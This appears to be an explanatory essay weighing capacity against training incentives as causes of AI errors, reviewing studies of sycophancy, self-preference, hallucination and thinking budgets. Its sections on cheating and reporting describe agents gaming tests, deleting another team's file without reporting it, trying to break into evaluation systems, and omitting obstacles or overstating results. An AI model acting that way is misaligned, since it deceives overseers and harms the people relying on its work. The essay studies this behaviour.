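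More recent measurements compare finished products, so they can't extend these trends. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that sycophancy still occurred regularly, sometimes to the point of confirming a user's delusions. That August, OpenAI described its new GPT-5 as substantially less sycophantic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy rate of 17.0%. Developers now try to train sycophancy out of their models, so a low rate in a new model doesn't show that greater capability reduced it.

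### Favouring whatever the model takes itself to be

People tend to think well of themselves, and models behave as though they do too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model is given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and writes one of them after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. An impartial model would favour itself on 50% of the words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 87% to 98%.

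The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface. They suspected that the website gives the model hidden instructions saying it is ChatGPT, and that without them it does not identify itself as ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-4o through this interface which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. They could therefore assign it a true or false identity with a single line of instructions.

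| Model | Name it could favour | Favoured its real name when told the truth | Favoured its real name when told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |

The models even favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when told that they were Kingo. Lehr and colleagues measured the effects in Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the answers. The four effects under true identities ranged from 1.4 to 7.1, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. But a model often gives nearly the same answer every time, which shrinks the spread and inflates d, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

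The bias also affected advice, but less strongly. The models rated job candidates who praised one model and dismissed another, and products that ran on one of them. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. Across all the scenarios, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, and instructing them to be neutral barely reduced the bias.

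It is unclear what a model would gain from favouring itself, since no rating earned it anything. A bias that changes sides so easily probably doesn't come from training to promote one company's products. The models seem more likely to have copied a habit from people, who tend to present themselves well when they write "I". Lehr and colleagues reject the idea that the models were merely playing a role, because a model playing a neutral adviser should have stopped favouring itself. That is a fair argument against deliberate performance, but a habit could easily persist despite an instruction to be neutral, as it often does in people.

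Lehr and colleagues didn't test whether this bias changes with model size, but a related bias seems to shrink as models grow. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answers and another model's. To account for cases where a model's own answer was better, they compared its choices with the combined verdict of three strong models. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the strong models chose them, while the 14-billion-parameter version chose its own 2.1 points more often. In Llama 3.1, the excess fell from 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters to 0.4 at 70 billion.

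Much of this may not be self-preference. Chen and colleagues paired every Qwen model with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, which presumably wrote much better answers than the smallest Qwen. Suppose the small model's answers were better 8% of the time. If it judged at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time and appear to favour itself by 42 points. A larger model that can tell good answers from bad ones would lose this apparent bias without any change in motive. Style also matters. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style cut one Llama model's excess from 18.7 points to 7.2. So this kind of self-favouring looks mostly like an error from limited capacity.

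### Political motives without a party

Models might also have absorbed human political loyalties from their training text. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving ten models the materials from four American studies of political opinion. In one study, people read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards moved closer to their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

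No model matched the human pattern well across the studies. The researchers compared average support for a policy under each set of instructions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy study, but the same model scored −0.26 on another. Many models declined to give an opinion, and only three gave enough answers to be compared on all four studies.

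This result shows only that the cues that sway people didn't sway models in the same way, not that models are impartial. A model without a party has little party loyalty to be reminded of. In Yang's medical experiment, some agents that had been given no persona analysed data less soundly when a sound analysis went against their prior views.

Models might show motivated reasoning if they were assigned an identity to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with assigned personas did so. For one of the four studies, they gave demographic descriptions to some of the models they tested. Those models' answers changed but still didn't match the human results.

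Together with the self-preference experiments, this suggests that we can't infer a model's motives from a list of human ones. Instructions can make a model take a side within one conversation, as when GPT-4o began to favour Gemini. Training can give it more lasting tendencies, such as seeking approval or high scores. A model may lack a political loyalty that neither instructions nor training gave it, even if it can describe that loyalty in detail.

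### Which models cheat

High scores are the most direct reward a model gets in training, so cheating to get them is a good test of the second half of the prediction. Gray Swan tested agents from 20 models in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

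The rates differ greatly. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's site and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
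| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. If capability alone determined cheating, we wouldn't expect the models to group so neatly by company, so training probably matters a great deal. But we can't separate the effects of capability and training using this table. Google's Gemini 4 models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could be because they are more capable, because Google changed the training, or both.

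*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), directly examines whether cheating is linked to capability. It uses cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not clearly do so more or less often, and AISI concludes that training substantially shapes the behaviour.

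Cheating rates from different tests aren't comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more temptation to cheat, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show that Anthropic's models have become worse since Sonnet 4.5.

The low rates at the top of the table show that highly capable models don't have to cheat often. But the companies may have changed the incentive. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often learn to cheat in training, when they earn a reward for passing a check without doing the task. A company can remove such rewards. In the search example, a penalty that covered every exploit also removed the failure at any level of capability.

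Some cheating may come from misunderstanding. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and some may have thought it was allowed. A better understanding of the rules should fix that, but it wouldn't fix the cases AISI also saw in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, which Thaman takes to suggest that models often see an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

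In the most striking case that AISI describes, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This fits the idea that models cheat less when they can succeed honestly. But people give more capable models harder tasks, so there may always be some that a model can't complete honestly.

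Even a rate of 0.8% adds up when an agent works all day. If an agent had that chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities, the chance that it would cheat at least once is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%

At 4.1% the chance is over 98%. These figures are illustrations, since the scenarios aren't a sample of ordinary work. AISI adds that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect. Poor detection would also make the measured rate too low, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

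### Reports that leave out the bad news

An agent can follow every rule while it works and still give a misleading account afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

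Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models were therefore able to report the obstacles, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the omissions. A reward for reports that sound successful would explain them, as it did for the good-news assistant. But the models may also have treated a missing file as something nobody wanted to hear about, in which case the instructions corrected a misunderstanding of the task.

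In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI found both limited ability and misleading reporting in one experiment. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

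The weak results are what we would expect from limited ability, and two newer models did better, although they already knew of the human method. The overstatement is harder to classify, because a model that judges its own experiments badly should sometimes undersell them. Errors in only one direction suggest another cause, which could be a reward for impressive results or a style copied from research papers, where people also tend to present their findings favourably. With only two models, the errors could also have run in the same direction by chance.

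### Teams in which nobody checks

Teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) traced much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

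Suppose, for illustration, that an agent checks for a safety problem 90% of the time when working alone, but only 20% of the time in a team of five, because each agent leaves the checking to the others. The chance that nobody on the team checks is 0.8⁵, or 33%, compared with 10% for the agent on its own. The team has five times the computation but misses the problem more than three times as often.

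Giving the agents more chances to talk, in a group chat or by criticising each other's work, did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. In the example, a lead that checked 90% of the time would bring the risk back down to 10% or less.

The agents may not have known whose job it was to check. They could also have copied this behaviour from human text, since people have the same trouble in groups. Limited capacity doesn't explain it well, because a single agent with less computation behaved more safely. Nor do incentives, because naming a lead helped without any change in what training had rewarded.

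An incentive could still play a part. If training rewarded each agent only for finishing its own work, checking another agent's work would take effort and earn no reward. To test this, researchers would have to reward the whole team for safety without naming a lead, and see whether the agents began to check each other's work.

Griffiths sees the ability to add processors as one of the advantages of machines, but adding more copies could make an error like this one worse, because each copy would have more other copies to leave the checking to.

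## Experiments that give a model more time to think

The most direct way to test whether a model makes an error because it has too little computation is to give the same model more time to think and change nothing else. If that was the cause, its answer should move closer to the truth.

A model allowed to think for longer won't necessarily do so, though. Like the students in Nairobi, models tend to stop well before they have to.

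### Six biases at four thinking budgets

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with an addition or rewording that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options and repeated each choice ten times. Four models could reason, with budgets of up to 8,192 tokens, and the other three answered directly. The experiment took 12,350 model calls.

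The score for each scenario is

score = k × (average choice with the change − average choice without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved the way people do. If an anchor raises the average choice from 5 to 7 on an 11-option scale, and people would also have moved upwards, the score is 0.2.

Kraishan recorded how many tokens of thinking each model actually used, which turned out to depend only loosely on the budget.

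| Model | Budget 0 | Budget 1,024 | Budget 4,096 | Budget 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan compared bias with the number of thinking tokens each model used, rather than the number it was allowed, because the budgets did not reliably control how much the models thought. Claude Haiku thought more with a larger budget, but stopped long before using it up. GPT-5.1 accepts only a general effort level, and it thought the same amount under all three positive budgets. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 thought for over a thousand tokens even with a budget of zero.

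The size of the biases did not reliably fall in any model as thinking increased. For Claude Haiku, each doubling of tokens changed the score by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than the same or similar models answering directly, by 0.031 on average, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.157).

Only anchoring ran in the human direction.

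| Bias | Average score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Same direction |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in every model, but scenarios vary too much to be sure |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Opposite in every model, but not statistically significant |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing choice) | −0.070 | Opposite in every model, but not statistically significant |
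| Availability | −0.035 | No clear effect |

A shortage of thinking doesn't easily explain the anchoring result. If the models had anchored because they stopped adjusting too soon, as in the earlier example of adjusting from 60 towards 100, thinking for longer should have weakened the anchor's effect. Claude Haiku also had thousands of unused tokens, so its token budget didn't limit it. A habit copied from human writing would explain the result better, though the experiment doesn't test where the anchoring came from.

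The negative scores are harder to interpret. Kraishan treats any change between the two versions as bias, because both contain the same relevant information. But he also suggests that the loss aversion scores are what we would expect from a model that maximises expected value. If so, the two versions weren't equivalent, and a model that found the better option by thinking would have counted as more biased.

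Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, or about 9% of the effect, and anchoring increased noticeably in one model. The result just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Five scenarios could hardly give a stronger result, because even a useless instruction would move all five in the same direction one time in 16. The instruction is worth testing on more scenarios, since a real effect would fit Stanovich's view that people often fail to correct an error because nothing prompts them to notice it.

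These results rest on only five scenarios per bias. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens of thinking on any scenario, and none was among the leading models by October 2026. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred tokens of thinking don't eliminate anchoring in Claude Haiku, but much weaker evidence about what a frontier model could do with a hundred times as many.

Other studies of anchoring have had mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, including one on price negotiations. It also cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. The first two studies compared different models, so the reduced anchoring could be due to differences in training rather than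 to more thinking.

### Giving in to a user who is wrong

Extra thinking reduces sycophancy in most models, though it shouldn't if they agree with users because training rewarded agreement. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked six models about 3,000 factual questions and a similar number of opinion questions. Some prompts added a wrong suggestion, either from the user ("I think the answer is...") or from "a Stanford professor". The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows how often they dropped a correct answer for the suggested one.

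| Model | User's suggestion, direct → reasoned | Professor's suggestion, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave sycophantic answers more often after reasoning. Across all six models, reasoning removed 2,533 sycophantic answers to factual questions and introduced 791 new ones, including 353 from Claude.

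A model that agrees with the user less often isn't always more accurate. Llama switched to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, about 4% of the time when it answered directly and 31% to 37% of the time with reasoning. Some of those answers may have improved on a wrong original, but others replaced the user's mistake with a different one.

When sycophancy remained, the written reasoning sometimes included a justification for it. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the one the user had suggested. Less often, it contained a false calculation or an invented fact that led to the user's answer. On questions of opinion, it typically listed only the advantages of the user's preferred option. Feng and colleagues call this deceptive, but we can't establish that from the text alone. A model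 that reached the user's answer through an accidental arithmetic error would write much the same thing.

Feng and colleagues also estimated which answer the model favoured at each stage of its reasoning, in the three models whose internal activity they could examine. In cases that ended in sycophancy, the model increasingly favoured the user's answer as it wrote. When reasoning corrected the error, the model moved away from that answer, usually without mentioning the user's suggestion. Extra thinking can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, as Kunda's account of people building a case for the conclusion they want would suggest.

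### Agreement from inability

A model may also agree with a user because it can't determine whether the user is right. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) distinguished this from giving up a known answer. They first asked eight models each question without hinting at the user's view. The user then pushed a wrong answer, or one side of an open question, for three more turns. The factual questions included logic puzzles, such as using a list of clues to work out which pet the Dane owns. For each puzzle, a program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to prove the pushed answer wrong.

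With reasoning switched off, the models ended up agreeing with the user in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to disprove the user's claim, and in 29.7% when it took 4 to 16 clues. Each easy question was paired with a hard one about the same puzzle, so the length of the clue list can't explain the gap.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether each model could solve the hard puzzles on its own. They counted a puzzle as solvable if the model's first answer was right in at least 80% of its other conversations about that puzzle, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. The models gave in 35.5% of the time on puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of the time on ones they could.

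Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated the test with maximum reasoning. Their rates of agreement on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. There were only twelve hard puzzles, though each appeared with 13 kinds of pressure. This result is the clearest support in these experiments for the first half of the prediction, because the same models stopped making an error once they had enough computation to check the claim.

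It also means that much of the agreement sycophancy tests measure may have little to do with a wish to please. Someone who can't solve a puzzle has some reason to accept a confident answer from someone who seems to have solved it. More computation should eliminate this kind of agreement, but agreement that training rewarded could persist.

On personal choices, where there is no fact to check, the eight models without reasoning endorsed the user's preferred choice in 77% of conversations, compared with 1.3% for well-known facts. That isn't necessarily an error, since people are entitled to make their own choices, but it shows how readily the models agree when neither evidence nor a trained rule prevents it.

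Even on questions with a right answer, reasoning doesn't always stop a model from agreeing with a wrong one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason about images, using only questions each model had already answered correctly. When the prompt included a wrong answer, the models adopted it between 17% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 60% (Mistral Small 4) of the time. On a set of mathematical problems, the researchers then gave the models back the reasoning they had written without pressure. This restored the right answer in 79.2% of the sycophantic cases, which suggests that most of the errors began in the reasoning, not in the final answer.

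Those rates are far above the 3.5% for puzzles that models could solve, but the two tests define ability differently. Islam and colleagues required one correct answer, which a model can get by luck. The problem was worst on pathology images, where the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, so a guessing model would have got half of them right and qualified for the test. Some of these failures may therefore also come from inability.

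### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Extra thinking might also change how predictable a model's errors are. Hägele and colleagues track this with the share of error that comes from variance (scatter between attempts) and not from bias (the part that repeats):

inconsistent share = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 1. A model's answers average 1.2, so their squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and their variance is 0.12. A better model's answers average 1.1 and have a lower variance.

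| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Better model | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The better model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but inconsistency accounts for a larger share of its remaining error because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues measured this share in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with about 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more inconsistent its errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern can't be due only to harder questions taking more reasoning.

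Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more accurate on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell with size about as fast on hard questions as on easy ones, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

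In a toy experiment with a cleaner result, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. If the better model in the table averaged nine answers, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, while its bias² would stay at 0.01. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 attempts. The method is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

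### Disputes over the inconsistent share

In the forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the results on model size are mixed and lean against the paper's emphasis on larger models being less consistent. He also objects to the measure, because a model that is almost never wrong can have an inconsistent share near 100%, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has a share of zero. A high share therefore gives little reassurance about a powerful system.

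One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they were studying only whether errors repeat across attempts. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the paper, pointing out that intelligence and inconsistency rose together in two of its three main comparisons. But those two are the toy experiment and a survey in which a few people ranked machines, animals, celebrities and institutions. The third, which tested actual language models, gave mixed results, so RobertM's reading of the evidence on size seems more accurate.

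The finding about length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to reach more plausible answers to a question than a short one, which may reach only one or two. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than from errors that arise as a model thinks.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments to find out why agents behave inconsistently in long tasks. An agent may forget something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and choose badly anyway. Repeating the forgotten information just before the decision should fix only the first failure, and prompting the agent to investigate should fix only the second. The post predicts that forgetting causes most of the inconsistency, which would make it largely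 an error of limited capacity, but nobody has run the test on these data.

### Why inconsistency is not a sign of limited capacity

An assistant can make the same error repeatedly without a motive, for example by counting a duplicated line twice every time, so repetition alone doesn't distinguish a motivated error from a slip.

An incentive can also produce errors that are mostly variance. Suppose an agent cheats in one run out of ten because training rewarded cheating. If a cheat counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. These figures are the same as for the better model above, so the inconsistent share is again 90%, although an incentive caused every error.

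Hägele and colleagues come closer to the division between capacity and incentives when they split the bias itself:

bias = (average behaviour − what training rewards) + (what training rewards − what developers intend)

Suppose five tests passed, training gives its highest score to a report of seven, and a weak model reports eight on average. The average report is three too high. One of those three comes from the model missing the number that training rewards, and the other two come from the reward itself. A more capable model might eliminate the first error, but it would then report seven every time, which is still two too many.

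The researchers worry that this second part would come to dominate as capability grows and the other errors disappear. Their worry is nearly the same as the second half of the prediction, but their experiments don't test it, because they chose tasks where they believed the reward matched the intention. The first part would also include habits copied from human text, so it isn't purely a matter of capacity.

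### Whether thinking goes where it is needed

If models manage limited computation well, they should use more of it where it helps. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* with 3,000 problems in which two of several variables determine an outcome. With 3 variables there are only 3 possible pairs, so checking each in turn is easy. With 16 there are 120, and it is usually better to go through the observations and cross off the pairs each one rules out.

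Versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3 mostly checked pairs one by one on small problems and moved towards crossing off pairs on larger ones. They switched less when the outcome depended on exactly one of the two variables being on, because each observation rules out fewer pairs under that rule. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew steadily longer as the number of variables and observations increased. R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while DeepSeek's non-reasoning model failed almost immediately if it had to answer without working through the problem first.

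Hu and colleagues conclude that resource-rational behaviour can emerge without a reward for saving computation. This goes further than their evidence, because larger problems need more writing whatever the model's strategy, and the researchers didn't measure whether stopping sooner would have given a better trade-off between accuracy and computation. They also suggest that long reasoning may just reflect the difficulty of keeping track of earlier results.

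Two other studies also found that models think longer on harder questions. *GIM* (2026) found that the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty across models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared how models and people find the best explanation for a set of facts. GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the items that took people longer, even after accounting for the length of the question.

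Even when a model thinks longer on harder problems, it may not think for the right length of time. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often write far too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model could solve only some of the time. It made little difference on easy questions, which the model got right anyway, or on the hardest ones, which it got wrong anyway. Extra thinking is therefore most useful on problems near the limit of a model's ability. On problems beyond that limit, a capacity error can look as persistent as one caused by an incentive.

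Some developers now penalize models for thinking during training. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which loses reward if it exceeds a token budget for a problem, and Inkling, whose training includes a penalty for every token. That penalty corresponds to the cost of computation in Lieder and Griffiths's formula. A model may therefore stop early because training rewarded brevity, in which case a mistake that looks like a lack of thought results from an incentive.

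### When more thinking lowers accuracy

More thinking can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer it has already reached. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty by the length of the shortest reasoning that gets a model to the right answer, and treats any reasoning after that point as redundant or harmful.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy fell from 52.1% when it wrote 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell by almost as much, from 52.4% to 48.2%, when the researchers forced the model to continue, which suggests that the first fall did not happen only because harder problems lead to longer answers. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest mathematics problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

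More reasoning can also reduce accuracy outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on complicated questions about what people know and believe. The best token limit for one Qwen model was 2,000 on one set of questions and 1,000 on another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

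These cases are evidence against the first half of the prediction if capability means computation spent per answer. The model had the knowledge to reach the right answer and nothing rewarded the wrong one, yet the error became more common with more thinking. The cases are weaker evidence if capability means how well a system achieves its aims, because a more capable model could learn when to stop thinking.

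## Experiments that change what a model is rewarded for

If an error comes from what training rewarded, changing the reward should change the error even if the model's knowledge and skill stay the same. New releases often change both ability and reward, but researchers who train a model themselves can change only the reward. They can then check that the model's ability hasn't changed, for example by making it answer every question and counting how many it gets right.

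Some of the clearest experiments of this kind concern hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

### Why models answer when they don't know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. The paper attributes these errors both to the prediction stage of training, which leaves the model without some facts, and to later grading, which does not reward it for admitting what it doesn't know.

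The argument about the prediction stage uses the fact that any language model can also sort statements into valid and invalid, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

rate of false answers ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones.
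- The misclassification rate is the share of mistakes on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, when the model accepts anything with a probability above 1/E.
- δ (delta) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. The prediction stage pushes δ towards zero.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the mix. If V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum rate of false answers of 2 × 50% − 2/364 = 99.5%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

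Models make fewer errors on most of the facts people ask about, because many texts mention them. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, for example. But if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been trained to predict text to make up at least 20% of birthdays. The share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

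None of this forces a model to answer. It could say "I don't know", but most tests give that reply the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability q then expects

q − L × (1 − q)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies this to a model that is 60% confident.

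| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score from answering | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Anything above 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a model that is 1% confident should guess. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but judging by its instructions, a fair answer containing falsehoods could still score higher than "I don't know". The paper argues that developers choose training methods and models by their scores on such tests, which rewards guessing. That seems likely, but the paper infers this influence rather than measuring it.

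### One failure with two causes

A model gives a false answer of this kind only when it can't work out or remember the right one and has a reason to answer anyway. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, getting 4 right by luck. It gives 36 false answers. If it learns 30 more answers and guesses the last 10 with the same success rate, it gives only 9. If it instead stops guessing without learning any more answers, it gives none, but it also loses the 4 correct guesses.

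So false answers can become rarer as models improve, even though the incentive to guess is as strong as ever. A drop in false answers doesn't show that this incentive-driven error has faded, because the model still guesses every time it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered by anyone, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

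Models can also make errors when no fact is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The word's tokens may be D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. More computation fixed that error, which fits the first half of the prediction, but it wouldn't supply the missing birthday.

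### Telling a model how it will be scored

The easiest way to change the incentive is to state the scoring rule in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked two OpenAI models the questions as usual, then again with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

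| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

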